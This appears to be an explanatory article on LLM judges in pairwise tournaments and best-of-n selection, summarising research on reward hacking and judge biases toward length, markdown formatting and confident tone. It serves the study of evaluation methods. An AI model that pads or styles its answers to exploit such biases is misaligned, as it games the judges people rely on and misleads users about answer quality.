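# Judge biases in pairwise tournaments that select among many sampled answers

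## How does a pairwise tournament pick one answer from many samples?

A language model builds an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of possibilities. Asking the same model the same question eight times can therefore produce eight different answers. Developers use this variation to get better results by sampling several answers and showing the user only the one they select. Each sampled answer is a *candidate*, and all the candidates for one question form a *pool* of size n.

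In a pairwise tournament, a language model called the *judge* receives the question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The results of several such comparisons determine the winner. The judge usually works without a reference answer. It may be a different model from the one that wrote the candidates, or the same model with different instructions.

### Why selection matters

If each attempt at a question independently succeeds with probability s, the chance that a pool of n attempts holds at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at 10%, eight samples give a 57% chance and fifty give more than 99%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this formula as its baseline and shows that it overestimates the chance when s is an average over a set of questions. Questions differ in difficulty, so many of the extra samples go to easy questions that the model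 has already solved, or to hard ones that it hardly ever solves.

Larger pools contain a correct answer more often, but selection methods can fail to pick it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a sample of mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 answers per problem, and for 98.44% with 10,000. The paper also tested standard methods for picking one answer from each pool. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 answers per problem, that method therefore missed an available correct answer on more than half of the problems.

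Some fields avoid this difficulty because software can check every attempt. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a test suite shows whether a program works in the cases it covers. On one such programming task, Brown and colleagues raised the share of solved problems from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Most questions people ask a language model have no such automatic check.

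The simplest substitute for a tournament is a majority vote, which returns the final answer that occurs most often in the pool. It requires answers that can be matched against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reaches the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As the pool grows, the vote almost surely settles on the wrong answer.

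### Two ways to use a judge

A judge can read the candidates instead of counting them. In *pointwise judging*, it sees one candidate at a time and returns a score or a verdict. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) describes this as the most common arrangement. The paper's pointwise prompt asks the model to act as a university examiner and give one answer a mark between zero and a maximum. In *pairwise judging*, the judge sees two candidates together and picks the better one.

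The argument for comparing answers in pairs is that it draws the judge's attention to where they differ. Guan and Du (2026) give an example in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, using a contest problem about counting the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle under a certain restriction, with rotations counted as different. One candidate fixes the 7 in place, finds eight arrangements, and stops there. Another follows the same steps, then multiplies by the seven positions the 7 could take and gets the correct answer, 56. A judge that reads only the first solution may well miss the omitted factor of seven, which is hard to overlook when the two solutions are side by side.

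Comparing answers in pairs is not always better than judging each one alone. Sandan and colleagues compared the marks of Llama judges with those of human experts. On average, a knockout with pairwise prompts brought the marks closer to the experts', but on machine translation their largest judge did better when it marked each text alone. They studied grading, which is slightly different from returning one answer. For selection, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a strong pointwise grader chose better proofs than either of two tournament formats.

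### Eight candidates in a knockout

In a *knockout*, the loser of each comparison drops out and the winner advances to the next round. Guan and Du trace one on a geometry problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The problem involves a triangle inscribed in a circle and asks for the length of a chord as a fraction. The correct answer is 113, the sum of the numerator and denominator. Two of the eight candidates had the correct answer. One of the other six gave 7, after wrongly squaring a ratio and then adding two chords as if they lay on one straight line.

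The first round had four comparisons. In two of them, a correct candidate met an incorrect one and won. The other two pairs held only incorrect candidates, so two wrong answers would advance whatever the judge chose. In each of the second round's two comparisons, a correct candidate eliminated an incorrect one. Both finalists were therefore correct, and either choice would give a correct answer. The knockout took seven comparisons in three rounds. Each comparison removes one candidate, so a pool of n always needs n − 1 comparisons.

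Only four of the seven comparisons set a right answer against a wrong one, and these decided the result. Guan and Du prompt the same judge model five times for each comparison, each time with a different criterion, such as calculation errors or edge cases, and settle the comparison by vote. The vote was split when the candidate that answered 7 was compared with a correct one. Three votes went to the correct candidate, one went to the wrong candidate, and one showed no preference.

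This pool had a second correct candidate as a backup, but a lone correct answer among eight has to win three comparisons in a row. Across Guan and Du's tasks with clear right answers, the vote picked the correct candidate in 78% to 92% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect one. At those rates, if errors were independent, a lone correct answer would win all three rounds about 48% to 79% of the time.

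Procedures differ in detail. Chen and colleagues draw the pairs at random in every round, have the judge compare each pair K times, and advance the answer that wins the majority. Sandan and colleagues let one candidate advance without a match when a round has an odd number of candidates. Like Guan and Du, they show the judge each pair in both orders, because the order can sway the verdict. Chen and colleagues also prove that a knockout's failure rate shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, assuming the judge is more likely than not to choose the correct answer in every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer.

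### The round-robin and the Bradley–Terry formula

In a *round-robin*, every candidate meets every other, and the usual rule is to select the one with the most wins. With eight candidates, the judge makes 28 comparisons, compared with seven in the knockout. With 100 candidates, a round-robin takes 4,950 comparisons and a knockout takes 99. Chen and colleagues propose a league that needs fewer comparisons than a round-robin. Each candidate meets a random sample of opponents, and the one with the highest average win rate is selected.

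The extra comparisons in a round-robin mean that a correct candidate can recover from one wrong judgment. It has six other matches, whereas a single loss eliminates it from a knockout. Guan and Du ran all 28 comparisons for each of 300 chess questions. The round-robin returned a correct answer for 75.67% of the questions and the knockout for 70%. The pool contained a correct answer for 80%.

Counting wins is fair when all candidates have faced the same opposition. When some pairs have never met, or have met more often than others, a statistical model can put the results on one scale. The standard choice goes back to a 1952 article by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each candidate i a number s_i, the *Bradley–Terry score*, and sets the chance that i beats j to the logistic function of the difference:

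P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two candidates with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring candidate a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed wins and losses most probable, and the candidate with the highest score wins the tournament. If every pair has met equally often, this produces the same ranking as counting wins.

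The formula gives each candidate a position on a single scale, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. An actual judge can violate this by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Guan and Du found that such cycles were uncommon but did occur, with the three preferences consistent in 89% to 98% of the triples they examined. Even a perfectly consistent judge can be wrong, and the scores track correctness only as far as the judge's preferences do.

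### Best-of-n and reward hacking

*Best-of-n* is the general name for sampling n candidates and returning the one that the selector ranks highest. A tournament is one possible selector. The more familiar one is a reward model, a network that developers train to predict human preferences and that assigns a single number, r(x, y), to an answer y to a question x. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write the rule as

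ŷ = argmax r(x, y_i), for i = 1, …, n

which means: score all n candidates and return the one with the highest score. It takes n evaluations and no comparisons.

A reward model's score only approximates quality, and picking the highest score favors answers that the model overrates. The top-scoring answer in a large pool tends to be good, overrated, or a bit of both. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The result is called *reward hacking*, which means a higher score on an imperfect measure without the quality it is meant to measure.

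In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as selection against a learned reward becomes stronger. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies selected answers by best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000. As selection became stronger, the proxy score of the selected answer kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first, peaked, and then declined.

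"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the best-of-n curve with R = d(α − βd), where R is the gain in gold reward over a single sample and d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the model would ordinarily write. In best-of-n, d depends only on n and equals √(log n − (n − 1)/n). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly, from about 1.1 at n = 8 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, the decline may begin far beyond the pool sizes that anyone uses or quite near them, depending on how good the proxy is. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and their decline began later.

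The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation and treated a reward model's scores as the truth. Later work has found the same pattern when checking answers against real correct ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rising and then falling as the pool grows. Yano and colleagues applied highly ranked reward models from 2025 to the answers that Brown and colleagues had collected, and accuracy often levelled off or dropped with larger pools. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, so the top score in a large pool can belong to a wrong answer. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, true quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or dip before it rises.

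### Bias and noise

A judge or reward model can err in two ways, and a larger number of queries helps against only one of them. *Noise* is random error, which repetition averages out. *Bias* is systematic error, which stays however often one repeats the query. Take a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and let a majority of repeated verdicts decide between them:

- Noise: a judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time, so the majority is right in 68% of cases with five verdicts and in about 98% with 101.
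- Bias: a judge that leans towards length picks the correct answer 40% of the time, so the majority is right in 32% of cases with five verdicts and in about 2% with 101.

Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain their curve. If the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, stronger selection would partly favor noise, but the gold reward would still rise. They suspect that the decline comes mainly from systematic errors that appear once selection reaches unusual answers. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

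Tournaments seem to have the same problem. When Guan and Du replaced their five criteria with one general question about which solution is better, accuracy on GPT-5.2's answers to the examination problems fell from 82.67% to 66.67%. Asking the general question five times per comparison raised accuracy only to 69.33%, so most of the loss was probably not due to noise.

Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained on pairwise comparisons, but this did not protect them. In a tournament, the judge compares two actual answers at a time during selection. A candidate cannot win on one inflated score because it has to beat a series of opponents. But a quality that the judge overrates can help a candidate in every match, so replacing scores with comparisons may not remove the weakness.

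## Does comparing answers in pairs escape reward hacking?

The case for comparison starts with what goes into a score. When a judge gives an answer 80 out of 100, the number depends partly on the answer and partly on things that all candidates for the same question share, such as how hard the question is and how strict the judge's scale is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes a candidate's score S as

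S = μ + ε

where μ is the average for the question and ε is the candidate's distance above or below that average. Subtracting one candidate's score from another's removes μ and leaves the difference in ε, which is all that matters for choosing between them. A pairwise judge goes straight to this difference. It needs no scale, and both answers meet the same standard in the same call, whereas a pointwise judge may be stricter in one call than in the next.

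Cancelling μ by comparing answers in pairs doesn't improve best-of-n selection, because μ raises or lowers every score for a question equally and so never changes which answer scores highest. The more useful advantage of pairwise comparison is that a judge that would give two answers the same score may still identify the better one when it reads them together.

### Ties and missed improvements

Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. Each prompt had four candidate answers, from two sizes of Llama model and two sets of instructions. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers, which many developers would accept as a sign of a usable judge, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much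 of the overall agreement came from prompts where the candidates were all good or all poor, and this agreement doesn't help in choosing among them.

Landesberg measures selection by *recovery*, the improvement over a random pick as a share of the improvement from perfect selection. Selecting by GPT-5's scores gave a recovery of 21.0%. The answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

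Ties explain much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its scale of 0 to 100, and two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. More than one answer almost always shared the top score, so the choice between them was often random. In Landesberg's illustration, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the selected answer has an average quality of 0.74, even if the judge is excellent at telling easy prompts from hard ones.

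Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to pick the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing ties. Ties fell from 59.8% under separate scoring to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. The pairwise judge chose a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that were not reflected in its separate scores.

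The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised recovery, and a choice between two answers is simpler than a choice among four. Landesberg also ran tests with four candidates, and the advantage didn't always last:

| Test | Judge | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, 3,741 prompts, few complete round-robins | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
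| Best of 4, 100 prompts, full round-robin | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of 4, 40 prompts, full round-robin | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In both full round-robins, comparison did worse than scoring and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the main set that the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, of these tests, the full round-robins are the most like a tournament. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the judge and the setting, and cites earlier work in which comparison amplified judges' existing biases.

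The main set also differs from a typical pool because its candidates came from several models and instructions. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew all four answers from one model. When GPT-4.1-mini scored those answers separately, recovery was just 2.2%, measured against a stronger judge's scores. The pilot did not test pairwise comparisons, so it is unclear how much they would have helped where the candidates are most alike.

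Breaking a tie is useful only if the judge picks the better answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Neither difference was significant. When the same judges had to pick a winner, their choices often changed when the comparison was repeated. Guan and Du let the judge state no preference because forcing a choice between two equally good or equally bad answers would add noise.

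There are also ways to break ties without comparing answers. On 500 of the prompts, Landesberg averaged five separate scores per answer, which cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A better judge made a larger difference. GPT-5.2 scored answers one at a time on a sample of 500 prompts and reached a recovery of 69.4%.

### The bias that remains in the scores

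Subtraction removes only what two answers have in common. Suppose that each candidate i has a quality q_i, and that the judge also responds to something else, such as length or a confident tone, which adds an amount b_i to the candidate's appeal. Suppose further that the judge prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(q_i + b_i) − (q_j + b_j)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with q_i + b_i in place of the score s_i. With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers s_i = q_i + b_i for every candidate, up to a constant shared by all of them. It cannot recover q_i separately, because the judge's choices depend on the sum. The tournament therefore produces the same kind of single-number reward it was meant to replace, and that reward includes the judge's bias.

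Suppose a short correct answer has q = 1 and b = 0, for a score of 1, and a long wrong answer has q = 0 and b = 1.4, for a score of 1.4. The wrong answer ranks first, and the judge picks the correct one in only about 40% of comparisons. If both answers were equally long and each had b = 1.4, the bias would cancel and the correct answer would win 73% of the time. A judge's bias toward a feature can therefore distort a tournament only if the candidates differ in that feature.

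Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general version of this result. The paper concerns people who compare answers with limited attention, but the algebra also applies to a language model. In Xing's version, the evaluator notices only part of the difference in quality, and the fitted score becomes

s_i = βq_i + b_i

where β measures how strongly quality affects the choice. The wrong answer wins most comparisons when its advantage in b is larger than β times its disadvantage in q. If the judge gives quality half its weight, so that β = 0.5, the long wrong answer above needs a bias of only a little over 0.5 to come out ahead. Xing points out that two answers can be hard to compare because they are nearly equal, or because a large difference is hard to notice. A fluent answer with a hidden mistake belongs to the hard-to-notice kind, and a Bradley–Terry fit treats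 both kinds as small differences in quality.

More comparisons cannot separate true quality (q) from judge bias (b). Suppose the long answer wins 60% of its matches against the short one, which corresponds to a lead of 0.4. A fair judge would produce this result if the long answer were better by 0.4, but so would a judge with a bias of 1.4 toward the long answer if that answer were worse by 1. Xing proves that without further assumptions about the biases, any set of true qualities is compatible with the same comparison results. Finding the bias requires information from outside the tournament, such as known correct answers or candidates that differ only in length.

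A knockout fits no scores, but if the judge follows the formula and repeats each comparison often enough, the candidate with the higher q + b wins each match, and the candidate with the highest q + b in the pool wins the tournament. Best-of-n would return the same candidate if it used q + b as its reward. A tournament can therefore fail in the same ways as best-of-n when it selects strongly on a flawed reward. For example, large pools tend to contain badly overrated answers, and one of these can win.

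As Landesberg's result shows, comparison can recover differences that a coarse scale hides, but these are differences in the judge's total preference, including its biases. Breaking ties improves the selection if quality dominates that preference. But suppose two wrong answers and a shorter correct one tie at 85. Picking at random gives a one-in-three chance of selecting the correct answer. If the judge slightly prefers length, breaking the tie by comparison may reduce that chance to almost zero.

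### Repeating the comparison

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority strengthens the effect of a bias. The judge with a 40% chance of picking the correct answer fell to 32% under a majority of five. In a knockout, this loss compounds over the rounds. A lone correct answer among eight must win three matches, so its chance of being selected is 6.4% with one call per match and 3.2% with five. Picking at random would select it 12.5% of the time. If the judge is instead right in 60% of calls, a majority of five raises the correct answer's chance from 22% to 32%.

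A judge may usually be right on some comparisons but usually wrong on others, a difference that its average accuracy hides. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of comparisons and 30% of the time on the rest has an overall accuracy of 70%. If it were right 70% of the time on every comparison, a majority vote over five calls would be right 84% of the time. For this judge, the vote is right only 72% of the time, because the gains on the easier comparisons barely outweigh the losses on the others. With 101 calls, accuracy falls to about 67%, below that of a single call, because the vote is almost always right on the easier two-thirds and almost always wrong on the rest.

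*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model of this kind to predict the accuracy of a jury made up of copies of one judge. It estimates how strongly the copies' errors correlate and concludes that majority voting is "not a generic reliability amplifier". Repetition helps when random variation causes many of the errors. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which studied ratings, found that a majority of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average.

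Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, asked five models to judge 4,000 pairs of answers on which Chatbot Arena users had already voted. They ran the whole procedure three times on a sample of about 500 pairs. Depending on the judge, all three verdicts were identical for 81% to 100% of these pairs, so repetition could remove fairly little noise. Yet median agreement with the users was only 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

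Han and Kim also counted how many verdicts a judge needed to agree with the voters about which of two language models was better overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs of models in this analysis. GPT-6 Luna did not reach stable agreement on 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts. On those pairs, its verdicts either favored the model that voters rated lower or were too evenly split. Han and Kim take this as evidence that bias limits the benefit of extra verdicts more than noise does. However, each pair of answers had only one human vote, and some of those votes were probably poor judgments. The study also ranked models across many prompts, where errors on single answers can cancel out, unlike in a tournament that selects one answer.

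### When the knockout guarantee applies

Chen and colleagues' proof that a knockout's failure rate can shrink towards zero may seem to contradict all this. Let g be the chance that a sampled answer is correct, and p a lower limit on the judge's chance of picking the correct answer in any pair with one correct and one incorrect answer. With n candidates and K calls per match, Chen and colleagues show that

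P(failure) ≤ (1 − g)^n + ⌈log₂ n⌉ × e^(−2K(p − 0.5)²)

provided that g is above zero and p is above 0.5. The term (1 − g)^n is the chance that the pool contains no correct answer. The rest of the formula limits the chance that a correct answer enters the tournament but a wrong one wins it.

The proof follows one correct candidate through the bracket. If it meets another correct candidate, a correct answer advances either way. If it meets an incorrect one, the majority of K calls picks the wrong answer with probability at most e^(−2K(p − 0.5)²). Adding up this risk over at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds gives the result.

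With g = 10%, p = 70%, 64 candidates and 100 calls per match, the formula limits the probability of failure to about 0.3%. If p is 55%, the same limit requires 1,600 calls per match, because the number of calls needed is proportional to 1/(p − 0.5)². Chen and colleagues also prove that the probability of failure falls as the pool grows with K fixed, even at one call per match, though more slowly.

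Everything depends on p being above 0.5, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that a share x of the candidates in one round is correct, and that the judge picks the correct answer with the same probability p whenever a correct candidate meets an incorrect one. A match produces a correct winner if both candidates are correct, or if one is correct and the judge picks it. The share in the next round is therefore

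x² + 2x(1 − x)p

If p is above 0.5, this is larger than x, so the share of correct answers rises each round. If p is exactly 0.5, the share stays the same and the tournament does no better than a random pick. If p is below 0.5, the share falls each round. Starting from 64 candidates of which 10% are correct on average, six rounds return a correct answer 76% of the time with p = 0.8, 26% with p = 0.6, and under 3% with p = 0.4. In the last case, the user would be better off with the model's first answer.

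The condition applies to each question separately. A judge that is right in 80% of comparisons across a benchmark can still be wrong more often than not on particular questions, and the proof does not cover those questions. Chen and colleagues saw this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Using two models together, they raised accuracy from 45% to 55% with a pool of 64 answers. They then selected the questions where the pool had held both correct and incorrect answers and the judge had picked the correct one more than half the time. In new runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. Selecting them required the answer key, so a user who doesn't know the answer to a question could not tell beforehand whether it was one of them.

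Chen and colleagues suggest that the condition is likely to fail on questions that depend more on knowledge, such as their test questions in philosophy. If the judge doesn't know the relevant fact, seeing both answers adds little, and its chance of choosing correctly may be close to or below one half. In engineering problems, by contrast, the judge can compare two chains of reasoning and find the step where they differ.

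For a judge that follows q + b, the condition requires every correct answer that the model might write to have a higher q + b than every incorrect one. The proof therefore covers only questions on which no wrong answer is overrated enough to beat a correct one, and reward hacking was already not a danger on those questions.

Their league, which selects the candidate with the highest average win rate, has a less strict condition: only some of the correct answers need a higher average win rate than every incorrect answer. The judge can therefore be wrong about some pairs and the league can still select a correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong answer with an unusually high win rate is enough to violate this condition, just as one wrong answer with too high a score is enough to make best-of-n fail when the scorer is imperfect. They argue that comparison is still safer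 because judges tend to compare answers more accurately than they check them individually, but Landesberg's full round-robins are a reason for caution about that claim.

### Preferences that no score can describe

The argument so far has assumed that a single score per candidate can describe the judge's preferences. But a judge's choices sometimes form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors, the example *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives. No set of scores can reproduce such *intransitive* preferences. They can arise when a judge focuses on different features in different pairs, for example a calculation error in one and missing detail in another.

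When a judge's preferences form a loop, the draw determines which answer wins a knockout. Suppose the judge always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and prefers all three to a fourth candidate, D. If A meets D in the first round, B beats C in the other match, and A then beats B in the final. The loop is symmetric, so whichever of the three is drawn against D wins. A round-robin gives A, B and C two wins each, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores. The equal scores show that the judge has no favorite among the three, but a tie-break still has to choose the answer.

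Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied loops with two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. When the judges compared answers from different language models, the ranking of the models depended on which one served as the common opponent. The order in which the judge read the answers caused some of the loops, but others remained after the researchers accounted for it. With GPT-4-Turbo, loops were most common among models of similar ability. This matters for selection because candidates sampled from one model are often similar too. Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin with Bradley–Terry scores, which brought their ranking of models slightly closer to that of human voters. A round-robin reduces the influence of the draw, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every match.

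Bradley–Terry can fail to fit even when there is no loop, because it requires leads to add up. If A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and A leads C by only 0.5, the judge still ranks the three consistently, but no set of scores reproduces all three leads. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes such preferences as having a cyclic component without being intransitive. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives a method for splitting comparison results into a part that a ranking can explain and cyclic parts. Xing shows that, to first order, a Bradley–Terry fit keeps only the ranking part.

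The dropped part can change the winner. In an example based on Xing's, A is the best of three candidates and B the second best. The judge prefers A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, A to C in 60, and B to C in 88. The better candidate wins every pairing, but B finishes first with 128 total wins to A's 120 because it beats C by a wide margin. A Bradley–Terry fit also puts B first. A would finish first if each pairing counted as a single win for the majority's choice, or in a knockout with enough calls per match.

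Chen and colleagues construct a very similar case, in which the league selects a wrong answer although the judge favors the correct one in every match. They also construct the opposite case, in which the correct answer usually loses to one wrong answer but easily beats another, more common one. The league selects the correct answer because it has the highest average win rate, while a knockout may eliminate it. Nobody can predict which format will handle the judge's errors better without knowing what those errors are.

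*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes preference models that give each answer several numbers instead of one, so they can represent a loop in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These models describe the judge's preferences more accurately, but they still don't identify the correct answer in a loop.

The misfit may also be small in practice. Xing analyzed about 15,000 human votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the pattern in the results, compared with the 2.5% that random variation alone would produce on average. The difference was large enough to rule out a perfect fit by any one set of scores, but the best set lost very little information. The votes came from people and were pooled over many prompts, so they are only a rough guide to how a language model would compare eight answers to one question. If language-model judges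 are similar, loops will mainly affect close matches, and the more serious errors will come from judges whose preferences contain no loops but who consistently rank an overrated answer first.

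## Do longer, better formatted and more confident answers win comparisons?

A judge that keeps choosing the longer of two answers may be biased, or the longer answers may be better. To tell these apart, experimenters change an answer's length, formatting or confidence of tone and keep its content fixed. Some show the judge two versions of the same answer, which a fair judge would call a tie. Others change the worse of two answers in this way and count how often the judge switches to it.

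Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. A language model rewrote the worse answer to add a trait, such as length, formatting or confidence, and the better answer to weaken it, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those where it still agreed with the human choice. In the paper's example, the correct answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The wrong answer is made longer with the opening "After detailed examination of the decimal values", better formatted with a bold heading, or more confident with the word "Undoubtedly".

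The table gives the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. The last two rows are reward models.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% |
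| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% |

The newest of these models date from 2025. The figures probably overstate the bias of the stronger models. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from the better answer to the worse one 384 times, but it also switched the other way, against the bias, 291 times, so many of its switches were probably noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias.

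A reward model's accuracy on unaltered pairs poorly predicts this weakness. Two of the reward models each judged about 83% of those pairs correctly, but adding the traits reversed 11% of one model's correct judgments and 23% of the other's.

### Length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs, each containing an answer and an expanded version that was about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so a fair judge scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12.

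Soumik also paired complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so even the judges that preferred answers without padding usually chose the longer answer when the extra text was useful.

Whether a judge rewards extra text depends on the kind of text. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding elaboration to a terse one with the same content, but marked answers down for obvious filler. Weaker judges may favor filler too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added the same innocuous padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but about 0.13 for the larger MiniMax models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that some judges that read images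 as well as text strongly favor the wordier of two equivalent answers.

A knockout can turn a moderate preference into a strong one. Suppose each of eight candidates from one model has an even chance of being padded, and padding doesn't affect quality. If ties count as half a win, Llama's +0.44 means it picks the padded answer in 72% of the pairs that contain one padded and one plain answer. A three-round knockout would then return a padded answer about 80% of the time with Llama as the judge, and about 41% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.

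In this example, the user gets a wordier answer of the same quality. The bias does more damage when a model's wrong attempts are long and its correct ones are short. It can also happen to favor the correct answer, as it would have in Guan and Du's counting problem, where the correct solution was the one with an extra step.

### Formatting

Soumik measured formatting bias in the same way, by comparing plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and only +0.10 for GPT-4o. In these tests, formatting swayed both Gemini models and Claude far more than length did. This was not true of GPT-4o, and for Llama the two effects were similar.

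Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is wide. People aren't a perfectly neutral standard, though. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting also swayed human judges.

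Formatting probably matters less in a pool from one model than these scores suggest. Candidates written by the same model under the same instructions often have similar formatting, and a bias towards a trait they all share doesn't favor any of them. Formatting matters more when the pool mixes models or instructions, or when a model only sometimes uses headings and lists.

Formatting is also easier to remove than length. Soumik recommends putting answers into the same format before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias only partly, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stripping the markup leaves no formatting for the judge to prefer, but some answers, such as those with tables or code, need their formatting to make sense.

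### Confident tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how an assertive tone affects judges, using tasks that software can check. Each prompt contained a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all the rules and others that broke one, two or three of them. It then made the rule-breaking answers sound more assertive. The judges were told to consider only whether an answer followed the rules.

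With the original wording, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B usually identified the answer that followed the rules. When the rule-breaking answer sounded more assertive, their accuracy in pairwise comparisons dropped sharply. The drop was largest when that answer broke only one or two rules, and accurate judging matters most in a tournament when the answers are this close in quality.

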